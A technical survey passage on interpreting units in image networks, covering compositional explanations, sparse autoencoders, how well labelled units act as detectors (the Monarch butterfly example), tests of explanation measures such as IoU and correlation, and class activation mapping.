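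La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, developed a search that is certain to find the formula with the highest IoU under the usual restrictions on its form. Where concepts overlap, 10 to 40 per cent of the formulas from beam search weren't the best ones. Even the best formula may describe a unit poorly. An IoU of 0.099 leaves most of the combined area unmatched, and Mu and Andreas acknowledge that much of what the units do remains unexplained.

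The proportion of polysemantic units also depends on how strong a response has to be to count. Mu and Andreas used only the top 0.5 per cent of activations. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) divides a unit's whole range of activations into bands and finds a formula for each. In a sample of 128 units, about 85 per cent responded to unrelated things somewhere in their range. Many of the formulas were lists of colours, such as "black OR blue OR grey", which suggests weak responses to almost anything rather than two or three definite meanings.

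Mu and Andreas also found that the better a formula described a unit, the more accurate the network was on inputs that strongly activated that unit. The correlation was 0.31, so the quality of the description accounts for about a tenth of the variation in accuracy.

### One set of weights for each photograph

Net2Vec fits one set of weights to all the photographs of a concept, so it assumes that the network represents every car in much the same way. Mikriukov, Schwalbe and Bade (2023), in *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions*, dropped this assumption by fitting a separate set of weights to each photograph, so that the weighted sum of the unthresholded activations reproduced the mask of the car in that photograph. They then grouped photographs with similar weights.

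The analysis covered six networks, four trained to classify ImageNet objects and two trained to detect objects in COCO. Cars fell into near, middle-distance and distant groups. The weights for cars, buses and trucks overlapped, as did those for bicycles and motorcycles. A single set of weights for "car" is therefore an average over several kinds of view, and a poor result with Net2Vec may mean that the network separates those views.

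In most of the layers Mikriukov and colleagues tested, the average IoU on COCO was between 0.55 and 0.77, far above any score in Network Dissection. But each score was measured on the same photograph used to fit the weights. They argue that a weighted sum is too simple to overfit, which is doubtful for at least one of their networks. Their standard vision transformer divides a photograph into 196 patches and represents each with 768 numbers. The sum has a weight for each of those numbers, so it has far more weights than patches, and some choice of weights can usually reproduce any pattern of patches, including a random one.

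The groups are better evidence than the scores because the researchers fitted the weights for each photograph independently, so the procedure did not force distant cars to have similar weights.

### Sparse autoencoders

All these methods can find only what somebody has labelled in photographs. A sparse autoencoder looks for combinations of units without using labels. It is based on the idea, known as superposition, that a network represents more features than it has units by giving each feature its own direction, a particular mixture of many units.

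The autoencoder takes the activations *x* of a layer, for example the 256 values at one image position, and approximates them as a sum of directions:

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i z_i\, d_i$$

Each *d*<sub>i</sub> is a direction, *z*<sub>i</sub> is the strength of that feature at this position, and *b* is a constant. There are usually more features than units. A second set of weights, the encoder, computes the strengths from *x*. Training adjusts both sets of weights to minimise the objective, which *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) gives in its standard form:

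$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|$$

The first term is the error of the approximation, and the second is a penalty on active features. A larger λ makes the autoencoder describe each position with fewer features. Instead of using a penalty, some versions keep a fixed number of the strongest features and set the rest to zero. The objective doesn't reward features for being meaningful to people, but researchers hope that a description with few features will use natural ones.

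In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) applied the method to InceptionV1, the convolutional network called GoogLeNet in the earlier comparisons. Gorton trained autoencoders on activations from ten positions in each ImageNet photograph and showed example features, each next to the most similar unit. Most recent work on images uses vision transformers instead.

Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, call the evidence inconclusive on whether these features match concepts better than units do. The studies they cite in favour of the features concern models of language and proteins, and other studies find the features unstable.

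For images, some of the evidence comes from a monosemanticity score introduced in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025). The score is high if the images that activate a feature are similar according to a separate image network. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, 2026) found that it hardly changed when they replaced a trained autoencoder with an untrained one, or even with random activations. A high score therefore doesn't show that training produced meaningful features.

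Klotz and colleagues compared features with human labels, as Network Dissection does with units, but for whole photographs. They used 312 bird attributes, such as a striped belly, and the object labels in COCO. For each label, their program picks the feature that agrees with it best. It then sets aside the photographs that this feature accounts for and picks another to cover the rest, up to a total of three features. The combination counts as active if any of its features is active.

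Combinations of up to three features matched the labels better than single features did in every type of autoencoder tested. Sparse autoencoders therefore haven't removed the problem Fong and Vedaldi described, because a concept can be spread over several features just as it can over several units. All the combinations also scored well below a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of the network's activations fitted using the labels. The activations evidently contain information about birds' bellies that small groups of features don't capture.

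The main comparisons are with untrained autoencoders and probes, so they don't show how the networks' own units would have scored. The networks were CLIP, an image-text model, and DINOv2, a self-supervised model. Neither was trained on scene labels.

Chiaburu and colleagues tested whether a description of an autoencoder's feature can be used to predict the feature's activations. A language model wrote each description from captions of image patches and the feature's activation on each patch. It then used the description to predict activations on other images. The correlation between predicted and actual activations, averaged over features, ranged from 0.02 to 0.43 across 27 combinations of autoencoder, network and dataset. Yet nearly all the autoencoders reproduced more than 90 per cent of the variance in the layer's activations. An autoencoder can thus approximate a layer closely with features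 that are hard to describe, though vague captions could also explain some of the low correlations.

### Information that is present but unused

Mikriukov and colleagues reason that if a weighted sum of activation maps can reproduce a concept's mask, the network stores information about the concept. This is fair if "stores information" means only that someone can extract it. The result doesn't show that the network uses the concept, because the weighted sum is a small, separate classifier that the researchers trained on labels the network never received.

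For example, a linear classifier fitted to the features of the 2014 object network could sort photographs by scene, but the network itself outputs only object labels. The network may use some information about scenes to identify objects, since a beach makes some objects more likely than others, but the classifier's accuracy can't show whether the network uses it.

In a more extreme case, Mikriukov and colleagues tested photographs of capybaras, which none of the networks had seen in training, as well as COCO and a second standard dataset. The capybara photographs gave the highest IoU of all, which the researchers attribute to the pictures being mostly simple close-ups. Since the networks could not have learned "capybara" as a category, the fitted weights must have combined features that the networks had learned for other purposes.

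The weights of a combination can be misleading too. Fong and Vedaldi suggest measuring a unit's contribution to a concept by the size of its weight, positive or negative, as a share of all the weights. In the lamp example, the window unit would contribute more to "lamp" than the lampshade unit. The window unit helps the researchers' classifier avoid mistakes, but the network's later layers may never combine the two units this way.

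A stricter test changes the concept in the image and checks whether the combination responds. Klotz and colleagues used an image generator to make pairs of photographs that differ in one respect, such as a bird with a plain or a spotted breast, or a street with and without an umbrella. In one type of autoencoder trained on the birds, adding features kept improving the match with the labels up to about 2,000 features, but the response to the edits peaked early and then fell sharply. Some of the matched features were probably responding to something that usually accompanies the attribute.

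Features that respond correctly to the edit follow the concept, but the network may not use them. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) therefore treats each feature as a hypothesis to test in controlled experiments. *SALVE* (2025) uses an autoencoder's features to edit the weights of an 18-layer ResNet, so a feature passes only if it affects the network's answers.

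*Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) compares autoencoders trained on DINOv2 from different random starting points. It finds that two features can have nearly the same direction but affect the output differently when removed, so their effects need to be tested directly. Pairs with similar directions have the same effect more often in layer 11 than in layer 6.

For a scene network, one could remove a learned combination in much the same way as a single unit. If *w* is the combination's weight vector, scaled to length 1, and *a* is the vector of activations at one position, then

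$$a' = a - (w \cdot a)\, w$$

leaves every direction at right angles to *w* unchanged but makes the weighted sum zero. If the network then did much worse on bedrooms after losing the combination for "bed", and lost little when the researchers removed random directions instead, that would be good evidence that it uses the combination. *Net2Vec* reports no experiment of this kind.

The closest evidence from scene networks is the ski-resort ablation in VGG-16, but the researchers chose those units for their effect on the output, not because together they marked snow or mountains. Mu and Andreas tried to activate units instead of ablating them. They used the formulas to choose image patches that should activate particular units, pasted the patches into photographs and changed the network's output in predictable ways. A pasted patch also activates many other units, so the change can't be attributed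 to the chosen unit alone.

Failure to find a concept is also only weak evidence that the network lacks the information. Fong and Vedaldi point out that their method finds only concepts that a weighted sum of activations can pick out. A network could hold the information in a form that takes a more complicated calculation to extract. Its later layers might be able to perform that calculation, since they apply several further steps to the activations.

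## How good a detector is a labelled unit?

A unit usually gets its name from the photographs that activate it most strongly. Judging a blood test this way would mean counting how many of the 60 patients with the highest readings are ill. That count wouldn't show how many ill patients had low readings, or how many healthy people a lower threshold would wrongly flag. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any ‘object detectors’ in the hidden layers of CNNs*, tested single units the way one would evaluate a medical test, and concluded that networks of this kind don't learn object detectors in their hidden layers.

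The study mainly examined an AlexNet trained on ImageNet. The network correctly classified 721,536 of about 1.3 million ImageNet photographs. For those photographs, the study recorded the activations of 233 units in conv5, 2,738 in the first fully connected layer (fc6) and 2,239 in the second (fc7).

The concepts were ImageNet's 1,000 categories, so a unit counted as selective only if it singled out one category, such as Monarch butterflies. A unit that responds to all dogs would look unselective by this standard, because ImageNet lists each breed separately.

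### Hits, misses and false alarms

Suppose a collection has 20 photographs with a lamp and 1,000 without. A lamp unit exceeds some threshold, or "fires", on 16 of the 20 and on 50 of the 1,000. Its recall is 16/20, or 80 per cent. Its specificity, the share of lampless photographs on which it doesn't fire, is 950/1,000, or 95 per cent. Informedness combines the two:

$$\text{informedness} = \text{recall} + \text{specificity} - 1$$

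The informedness in this example is 0.75. A unit that fires equally often with and without a lamp scores 0, and a perfect detector scores 1. For each unit, Gale and colleagues tried every category and threshold and kept the highest score, called the maximum informedness.

The lamp unit is much less precise. It fired on 66 photographs, and only 16 of them, or 24 per cent, contain a lamp.

Gale and colleagues also measured recall at perfect precision, which doesn't need a chosen threshold. It sorts the photographs by activation and gives the share of the category's examples that come before the first mistake. If the lamp unit's ranking starts with three lamps and then a bright window, its recall is 3/20, or 15 per cent. A score of 100 per cent would mean that every lamp photograph activates the unit more than any other photograph does. Psychologists call such a unit a "grandmother cell", after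 the idea of a brain cell that responds only to one's grandmother. Jeffrey Bowers, a co-author, had earlier found units like this for letters and words in small recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step, but Gale and colleagues found none in AlexNet.

The results depended heavily on the measure. To approximate the 2014 precision measure based on crowdworkers, Gale and colleagues took the 60 photographs that activated a unit most and computed the share from the most common category. In fc7, 14 units scored above 90 per cent on this measure, while 1,487 had a class selectivity above 0.9. The highest recall at perfect precision in the network was 8 per cent, for unit 255 in fc7, which had a precision of 97 per cent for Monarch butterflies. At least one photograph of something else activated this unit more strongly than 92 per cent of the Monarch photographs did.

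Recall at perfect precision is a strict test, because counting stops at the first error. ImageNet gives each picture only one label, so a picture of a Monarch butterfly on a daisy could count as an error if its label is "daisy". Gale and colleagues therefore also measured recall allowing 5 per cent errors, and found a similar pattern.

### The Monarch butterfly unit

The main example is unit 1199 in fc6. Of the 60 photographs that activate it most, 59 show Monarch butterflies, well above the 2014 criterion for a detector. Its class selectivity is 0.92. Anyone who looked only at those 60 photographs would call it a Monarch butterfly unit.

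The collection contains 1,241 Monarchs, so the 59 in the list of 60 photographs are less than 5 per cent of them. This figure alone isn't evidence against the unit, because a list of 60 can't contain more than 60 Monarchs. Stronger evidence against it is that its activation on Monarchs ranges from 0 to 95, with a mean of 39.2, and that 72 of them (5.8 per cent) don't activate it at all.

The unit outputs zero for 596,734 photographs, or 83 per cent of the collection. By these counts, it activates to some degree for about 94 per cent of Monarchs and about 17 per cent of other photographs. It clearly distinguishes Monarchs from other things, but it also activates for more than 100,000 photographs that don't show Monarchs.

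No threshold gives the unit both few false positives and few misses. Its maximum informedness is 0.82, but Gale and colleagues report that at the threshold giving this value, over 99 per cent of the photographs on which it fires are not Monarchs. Raising the threshold until only the top 60 photographs remain reduces that share to 2 per cent, but the unit then misses 95 per cent of the Monarchs.

### Why an accurate unit can be wrong most of the time

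Much of the 99 per cent error rate comes from the rarity of Monarchs, which make up one in 581 of the photographs. Even a unit that fired on 95 per cent of Monarchs and only 5 per cent of everything else would fire on 1,179 Monarchs and about 36,000 other photographs, so 97 per cent of its firings would be wrong.

The best unit in the study, number 3290, also responds to Monarchs and has a maximum informedness of 0.91. Since informedness equals recall minus the share of other photographs on which the unit fires, and recall can't exceed 1, the unit fires on at most 9 per cent of the 720,295 other photographs. The share of its firings that are wrong is therefore at most

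$$\frac{0.09 \times 720{,}295}{0.09 \times 720{,}295 + 1{,}241} = \frac{64{,}827}{66{,}068} \approx 98.1\%$$

Gale and colleagues report that over 99 per cent of this unit's firings are wrong, which is inconsistent with their other figures. To exceed 99 per cent, the unit would have to fire on more than 17 per cent of the other photographs, and its informedness would then be below 0.83. Their figure for unit 1199 is also slightly too high. That unit has zero activation on 72 Monarch photographs, so its recall can't exceed 94.2 per cent at any threshold above zero. With an informedness of 0.82, at most 98.7 per cent of its firings can then be wrong. Rounding doesn't explain either mismatch, but both are small, and nearly all the firings are wrong either way.

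More confusingly, the paper uses "false alarm rate" for two different quantities. The methods section defines it as the share of photographs outside the category on which the unit fires. The results section uses it for the share of the unit's firings that are wrong, which one chart labels "false alarm proportion". For unit 3290, the first quantity is at most 9 per cent and the second is about 98 per cent. A unit that really fired on 99 per cent of photographs outside its category would have an informedness of at most 0.01.

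The share of wrong firings also depends on the collection. With the same recall and specificity, unit 3290 would do much better on a collection with more Monarchs. The figures below assume the worst case that its informedness allows, in which it fires on every Monarch and on 9 per cent of everything else:

| Monarchs in the collection | Firings that are correct |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 92% |
| 1 in 10 | 55% |
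| 1 in 100 | 10% |
| 1 in 581 | 1.9% |

The first row corresponds to a balanced test, which gives photographs with and without the object equal weight. Balanced accuracy is informedness on a different scale:

$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{1 + \text{informedness}}{2}$$

Unit 3290 has a balanced accuracy of 95.5 per cent and unit 1199 has 91 per cent. Both are higher than the 85.6 per cent of the aeroplane unit that other researchers presented as a success in 2020. The two groups disagree mainly about which measure to use when deciding whether a unit is a detector, and less about how units behave.

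Maximum informedness treats one percentage point of recall as equal to one point of specificity. For Monarchs, a point of recall is about 12 photographs and a point of specificity is about 7,200, so the threshold with the highest informedness accepts hundreds of false alarms for each extra butterfly. Someone trying to find Monarchs in this collection would set the threshold much higher. Reporting the share of wrong firings at the maximum-informedness threshold therefore makes the units look worse than they would at a stricter one, although their low recall at perfect precision shows that a strict threshold wouldn't make them good detectors either.

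Each measure answers a different question:

| Measure | Question | Effect of a rare object |
|---|---|---|
| Precision of the top 60 | What do the strongest responses have in common? | Lower score |
| Recall at perfect precision | How many examples rank above everything else? | Lower score, since more photographs can end the count |
| Informedness or balanced accuracy | How much more often does the unit fire when the object is present? | None |
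| Share of wrong firings | If the unit fires, how likely is it that the object is absent? | Much higher share |

The last question matters to a person who wants to use one unit as a detector. It matters less for the network's classification, because later layers combine many units and don't apply a threshold to each. A unit can be useful evidence without being a good detector. When unit 3290 fires, the odds that the photograph shows a Monarch rise at least 11-fold. If three units had the same rates and made their errors independently, a photograph on which all three fired would show a Monarch about 70 per cent of the time, even in this collection. Real units probably share many of their errors, so the gain would be smaller.

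Gale and colleagues accept that the word "detector" is partly a matter of terminology. They suggest that a unit might be called one if some threshold gives more hits than misses and more hits than false alarms. To meet this standard for Monarchs in their collection, a unit would have to fire on at least 621 of the 1,241 Monarch photographs, and on fewer other photographs than Monarch ones. Even a unit that fired on every Monarch could fire on only about 0.17 per cent of the other photographs. The standard is reasonable, but whether a unit meets it depends partly on the collection. Unit 3290 would meet it easily in a balanced collection.

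For a scene network, the natural collection is photographs of places, where many objects are more common than Monarchs are in ImageNet. But if beds appeared in only four of the 365 scene categories, about 1 per cent of photographs would contain one, and nine out of ten detections by a bed unit as good as unit 3290 could be wrong.

### Three units for buses

To find out whether newer networks contain better detectors, Gale and colleagues examined the units with the highest Network Dissection scores for "bus" in three networks. They chose buses because ImageNet has three categories for them: school bus, trolleybus and minibus. Two of the networks had learned from scenes. The last column gives the share of buses among the photographs that activate the unit most:

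| Network | Training data | Mean activation on buses | Mean activation on other photographs | Class selectivity | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | ImageNet | 72.5 | 22.8 | 0.52 | 0% |
| GoogLeNet | Places365 | 41.0 | 11.8 | 0.55 | 27% |
| VGG-16 | Places365 | 157.6 | 15.2 | 0.82 | 53% |

None of the three units reached the 75 per cent required in 2014, so they aren't detectors by the original criterion. They are still object-selective. On average, the two GoogLeNet units respond three times as strongly to photographs of buses as to other photographs, and the VGG-16 unit responds ten times as strongly. Both scene-trained units did better than the one trained on object labels, but three units are far too few to compare types of training.

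Gale and colleagues' test was also harder than the one in 2014. The 2014 crowdworkers saw the active region of each picture, so they could recognise a bus whatever the picture's category. Gale and colleagues relied on ImageNet's labels, and a photograph labelled "traffic light" may well contain a bus. The scene networks had also not been trained on pictures like ImageNet's. Counting the unlabelled buses in the top photographs might raise the two scene units' precision. Unlabelled buses are less likely to explain the result for the ImageNet-trained GoogLeNet unit, which had no labelled bus among its strongest responses.

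This is the study's only direct evidence about scene networks. The Monarch units come from the fully connected layers of an object network, whereas other researchers had reported object detectors in convolutional layers. The warning about top images applies to both object and scene networks, but the study doesn't measure how many of a scene network's object units would fail the same tests.

### Asking people to read synthetic images

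Researchers can also generate an image that strongly activates a unit, instead of choosing from existing photographs. In activation maximization, a program starts with an arbitrary image and repeatedly changes it to increase the unit's activation. Changing pixels directly tends to produce noise, so Gale and colleagues used a generator network to produce the image and adjusted the network's input numbers for 200 steps.

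They made 100 such images for each unit and arranged them in a 10 × 10 panel. The panels covered all 256 conv5 units of the ImageNet-trained AlexNet, 2,048 units in fc6 and 995 of the 1,000 output units. Five or six people judged each panel, saying whether the images had an object, an animal or a place in common and naming it if so. They were told to answer "no" if the images shared only a colour, shape or texture.

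| Layer | "Yes" answers | Units with at least 80% "yes" | Of these, units where people agreed on the object |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv5 | 21.7% | 4.3% | 89.5% |
| fc6 | 21.0% | 3.1% | 80.4% |
| Output | 71.2% | 59.3% | 96.5% |

Only 4.3 per cent of conv5 units, about 11 of the 256, had images that consistently looked like an object. For these units, the name people gave matched the category of the unit's most activating photograph in about a third of cases. For example, people saw dogs in the images for unit 183, and its most activating photograph was of a flat-coated retriever. But the category with the highest mean activation was "monitor", so a name based on class selectivity would have been different.

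The output units are a useful control because each one has a known category. People consistently saw an object in only 59.3 per cent of these units' panels. The method therefore misses about four in ten units known to stand for a category, so the 4.3 per cent for conv5 is probably too low. Network Dissection had matched 19 per cent of conv5 units in an AlexNet trained on ImageNet to an object. The difference could be partly due to the low detection rate of the synthetic-image test and partly due to how strict the two tests are. Participants also had no reason to say "yes" to a texture or a fragment without a name, so a unit that got a "no" may still respond to something specific.

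Gale and colleagues did not repeat this experiment with a scene network. Scene-trained AlexNets have more object units by other measures, so their synthetic images might be easier to interpret, but the 4.3 per cent figure is not evidence of this.

### Testing the measures

The butterfly example shows that a measure can give a high score to the wrong thing. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) examined the measures systematically, starting by expressing evaluations from 19 earlier studies in a common form.

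A unit's activations on a set of inputs form a list, *a*, with one number per input. A proposed label forms a second list, *c*, with 1 for each input that it fits and 0 for the rest, or a probability in between. An evaluation is then a function of the two lists. If *B*(*a*) is 1 wherever the unit fires and 0 elsewhere, three familiar measures become

$$\text{precision} = \frac{B(a)\cdot c}{\lVert B(a)\rVert_1}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{B(a)\cdot c}{\lVert c\rVert_1}, \qquad \text{IoU} = \frac{B(a)\cdot c}{\lVert B(a)\rVert_1 + \lVert c\rVert_1 - B(a)\cdot c}$$

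The double bars count the 1s in a list, so each numerator counts the inputs where the unit fires and the label fits. In the 2014 study, crowdworkers supplied *c* for only the top 60 images. Network Dissection takes *c* from pixel masks, with one entry per pixel. The studies also use different images and combine the lists differently.

Zhou and colleagues treated a unit as a predictor of its label. Oikarinen and colleagues treat the label as a prediction of when the unit will fire, so they swap the names "precision" and "recall". Both conventions are valid, but this section uses the earlier one, in which precision is the share of a unit's firings that fit the label.

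Their motivating example has six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A unit fires on the dogs and the cat, so the right label is "pet". Other labels score as follows:

| Label | Precision | Recall | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Only IoU ranks "pet" above the other labels, because precision ties it with the overly general "animal" and recall ties it with the overly specific "dog" and "cat".

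Two checks generalise this example. The missing labels test deletes a random half of the 1s in *c*, as if the label had become too specific. The extra labels test adds random 1s until there are twice as many, as if it had become too general. A good measure should give a lower score to both altered lists. Oikarinen and colleagues require a drop of at least 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for more than 90 per cent of units. They ran the tests on eight sets of units from image and language networks, including an 18-layer ResNet trained on Places365, and on simulated units that match their concept perfectly. The table gives the average share of real units whose score fell:

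| Measure | Half the labels removed | Labels doubled | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 98.7% | 0% | Fails |
| Recall | 45.7% | 99.8% | Fails |
| Balanced accuracy | 64.2% | 99.5% | Fails |
| Difference in mean activation | 59.8% | 99.3% | Fails |
| Average precision | 99.2% | 95.6% | Borderline |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | Passes |
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% | Passes |

Average precision is borderline because it fails for simulated units whose concept is present in half of the inputs. Besides IoU and correlation, three measures passed: cosine similarity, the F1-score, and a version of the area under the precision-recall curve in which the label predicts the unit. The F1-score always ranks labels in the same order as IoU, so reporting both adds little.

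Informedness is balanced accuracy on another scale, so it fails the missing labels test too. The reason is again the base rate. For a perfect unit whose concept appears in a share *γ* of the inputs, deleting half the labels lowers balanced accuracy by only

$$\frac{\gamma}{2(2-\gamma)}$$

Balanced accuracy would give a perfect Monarch unit almost the same score for "Monarch" as for a random half of the Monarchs. The difference is only 0.04 percentage points, compared with 2.6 points for a concept in a tenth of the inputs. Balanced accuracy doesn't account for how rare an object is, which helps when comparing how units respond but is a drawback when choosing the exact label.

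Each side of the dispute over detectors therefore used a measure that fails one of the checks. Precision, used in 2014, can't expose a label that is too general, and informedness, used in 2020, is poor at exposing one that is too specific. Each measure still has uses. The checks concern the choice of label, while Gale and colleagues were asking how well a unit separates one category from the rest. Oikarinen and colleagues advise against relying on a failing measure alone, and they regard passing the checks as necessary but not sufficient.

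The result supports Network Dissection's use of IoU. In the last convolutional layer of the scene-trained ResNet, IoU fell for nearly all 512 units in both tests. But the researchers had defined each unit's correct label as the one with the highest IoU, which favours IoU. In the same network's output layer, where the correct label is known, IoU fell for only 57 per cent of units when half the labels were removed. IoU passes overall only because the other settings raise its average.

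A likely cause is that deleting labels hardly changes the IoU when a unit fires on far fewer images than the label covers. If a unit fires on 5 images, all among the 100 that fit the label, the IoU is 5/100, or 5 per cent. After half the labels are deleted, the unit fires on 2 or 3 of the 50 images still labelled and 2 or 3 that no longer are, so the IoU is about 2.5/52.5, or 4.8 per cent. Chance could easily hide a difference this small. Network Dissection's small regions may cause the same problem for common concepts, in addition to limiting the maximum score.

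Oikarinen and colleagues also checked whether each measure scores a unit's true label higher than false ones, mostly using output units. On a scale where 1 is perfect, correlation averaged 0.88, IoU and balanced accuracy both 0.81, average precision 0.69 and precision 0.67. Correlation may do best because it uses the whole range of activations instead of a threshold. Cosine similarity scored nearly as well, but in one network its score dropped from 0.90 to 0.04 when the researchers added 1 to every activation, even though this need not change what the network does. The researchers acknowledge that hidden units may behave differently from output units.

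The errors that motivate the tests also occur in practice. The label "cat" is too specific for a unit that responds to both cats and buses, and "bird" is too general for one that responds only to flying birds. "Monarch butterfly" is both too specific and too general for unit 1199, since many other things activate the unit and its activation is zero for some Monarchs.

### Labels without pixel masks

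Most newer methods avoid the cost of pixel masks by letting other networks decide which pictures fit a label. CLIP-Dissect, which Oikarinen and Weng published in 2023, uses CLIP, an image-text model, to rate how well each photograph fits each word in a list. It needs neither masks nor labels for the photographs, and the list can contain any words. To choose a label, it can use a score that Oikarinen and colleagues write as

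$$\sum_{i\,:\,B(a)_i = 1} \big[\log c_i - \lambda \log \bar{c}\,\big]$$

Here *c*<sub>i</sub> is the fit between the word and photograph *i*, and *c̄* is the word's average fit over all photographs. The sum covers only the photographs on which the unit fires. The first term raises the score of words that fit those photographs, and the second lowers the score of words that fit almost everything. For a bed unit, "room" and "bed" may both fit the top photographs well, but "room" also fits thousands of others, so a large enough *λ* gives "bed" the higher score.

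This score gave inconclusive results in the 2025 checks because its success depends on *λ*. In the scene-trained ResNet, doubling the labels lowered the score for every unit in the last convolutional layer but for none in the output layer. With a small *λ*, the score behaves much like the precision of the strongest responses and can't be used to rule out a label that is too general.

Other methods generate a description instead of choosing from a list. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025), a paper on crowdsourced tests of automatic labels, identifies MILAN as the first of these. MILAN trains a small network to describe the images that activate a unit most, while Describe-and-Dissect uses existing language models and needs no training of its own. Both methods start from the strongest responses, so, like the 2014 crowdworkers, they miss what the weaker responses would show. Linear Explanations describes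 a unit as a weighted sum of concepts, such as "3 × dog + 2 × cat", which suits units with several meanings.

*Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) adds contrastive examples to the images given to the labelling model, and tests whether this improves the labels of ResNet units and of features from sparse autoencoders. Without such examples, a model given only pictures of beds in bedrooms can't tell whether the unit responds to beds or to bedrooms. *LINE* (2026) uses a language model and an image generator to search for a label over several rounds, and produces pictures along with the text. It claims the best results so far, but reports that for units with several meanings the search may follow only one of them. It may also work poorly on medical and satellite images, which general-purpose generators don't depict well.

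Labels from an image-text model contain errors. Oikarinen and colleagues measured the effect by replacing ImageNet's human labels with ratings from SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP. For the 1,000 output units of a vision transformer, correlation's score for picking out the true label fell only from 1.00 to 0.97. When they added 400 units and labels for broader categories, the score fell from 0.94 to 0.70. SigLIP's ratings appear good enough to tell one narrow category from another, but much less reliable for choosing between a narrow label and a broader one that also fits. Object units in scene networks pose this problem, since "bed", "furniture" and "bedroom" can all fit the same photograph.

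Some researchers test a label such as "lamp" by generating new pictures of lamps and checking whether the unit responds. This goes beyond the top activations, because the generator draws lamps whether or not they activate the unit. To see whether the response is specific to lamps, the researchers compare it with the response to ordinary photographs, which they count as lamp-free even though many contain lamps. Oikarinen and colleagues point out that this resembles the missing labels test, so researchers have used measures that tolerate missing labels, such as the difference in mean activation. Those measures also tolerate a label that is too specific. If a unit responds to all lamps, generated pictures of "brass desk lamps" will activate it strongly, and the narrow label will look correct.

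One proposal is to combine two tests. Generated pictures can be used to estimate recall, which is how often the unit fires when the object is present. People can estimate precision by judging how many of the unit's strongest responses in real photographs fit the label. The F1-score can then be computed from the two estimates.

As of 2025, Oikarinen and colleagues knew of no study with human judges that had used a measure passing both checks. A major reason is the cost of collecting human judgements. Measuring precision requires them only for the images on which a unit fires, while IoU or correlation requires them for the whole collection, including the many images that don't contain the object. Researchers could show people more of the strongly activating images and then weight the answers to correct for the uneven sampling. Without that correction, the original bias returns. When Oikarinen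 and colleagues took 25 images from the top 0.2 per cent of activations and 25 at random, correlation no longer passed the extra labels test.

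## Locating objects with a network trained on image labels

Single units make poor detectors, but a network's output depends on all the units in a layer together. *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* introduced class activation mapping (CAM), which adds up the activation maps of the last convolutional layer to show which parts of a photograph raised the score for a class. *Net2Vec* fitted the weights for its combinations of units to labelled pixels. CAM instead uses the network's own classification weights, so the network certainly uses the combination.

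### From class score to map

CAM requires a network with a simple ending. After the last convolutional layer, the network averages each unit's activation map into one number, a step called global average pooling. It then computes each class score as a weighted sum of these averages. If *f*<sub>k</sub>(*x*, *y*) is the activation of unit *k* at one of *N* positions, and *w*<sub>k</sub><sup>c</sup> is that unit's weight for class *c*, the score is

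$$S_c = \sum_k w_k^c \,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{x,y} f_k(x,y) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x,y}\;\sum_k w_k^c f_k(x,y)$$

The second form only changes the order of addition. Its inner sum gives one number for each position, and the grid of these numbers is the class activation map:

$$M_c(x,y) = \sum_k w_k^c f_k(x,y)$$

The average of the map is the class score, so each cell shows how much its position contributed. The researchers set the formula's constant term to zero because they found that it hardly affects classification.

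Suppose the hotel bedroom with the bed, desk and lamps gives maps of only four cells, and the last layer has three units:

| | Weight for "bedroom" | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bed unit | 2 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Lamp unit | 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Desk unit | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Map for "bedroom" | | 4 | 0 | 12 | 0 | 4 |

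The score from the averages is 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 − 1 × 1 = 4, the same as the average of the map. Most of the score comes from the bottom left, where the bed is. The foot of the bed extends into the bottom right, but the desk unit cancels its contribution there. If the weights for "home office" are −1, 1 and 3, the same three units give a map of 4, 0, −6 and 10, which peaks at the desk.

Real maps also differ by class. In one photograph of a domed building, the map for "dome" highlights the round upper part, and the map for "palace" highlights the flat part below.

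### Boxes drawn from the map

To turn a map into a box, the researchers kept the cells above 20 per cent of the map's maximum and drew the tightest box around the largest connected region. In the example, the threshold is 2.4 and the two cells on the left pass it, so the box includes the lamp and cuts off the foot of the bed.

This method was tested on ImageNet with a modified GoogLeNet. Some of the network's later layers were removed, which gave a grid of 14 × 14 cells instead of 7 × 7, and a convolutional layer with 1,024 units was added before the pooling step. The network could make five guesses per photograph, each with a class and a box. A photograph counted as an error unless at least one guess had the right class and a box whose IoU with the true box was above 0.5.

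| Network | Training labels | Top-5 localisation error |
|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | Boxes | 26.7% |
| OverFeat | Boxes | 29.9% |
| AlexNet | Boxes | 34.2% |
| GoogLeNet with CAM, special rule for boxes | Image labels | 37.1% |
| GoogLeNet with CAM | Image labels | 42.9% |

The researchers call CAM's error rate of 37.1 per cent remarkably close to AlexNet's 34.2. The comparison favours CAM, because a wrong class also counts as an error and CAM's GoogLeNet is a much better classifier than AlexNet. A GoogLeNet trained with boxes has an error rate more than ten points lower than CAM's. CAM's result also relies on a special rule, which submits a tight and a loose box for each of the two likeliest classes and a loose box for the third. The researchers adopted this rule because it improved results on validation photographs, for which they had boxes.

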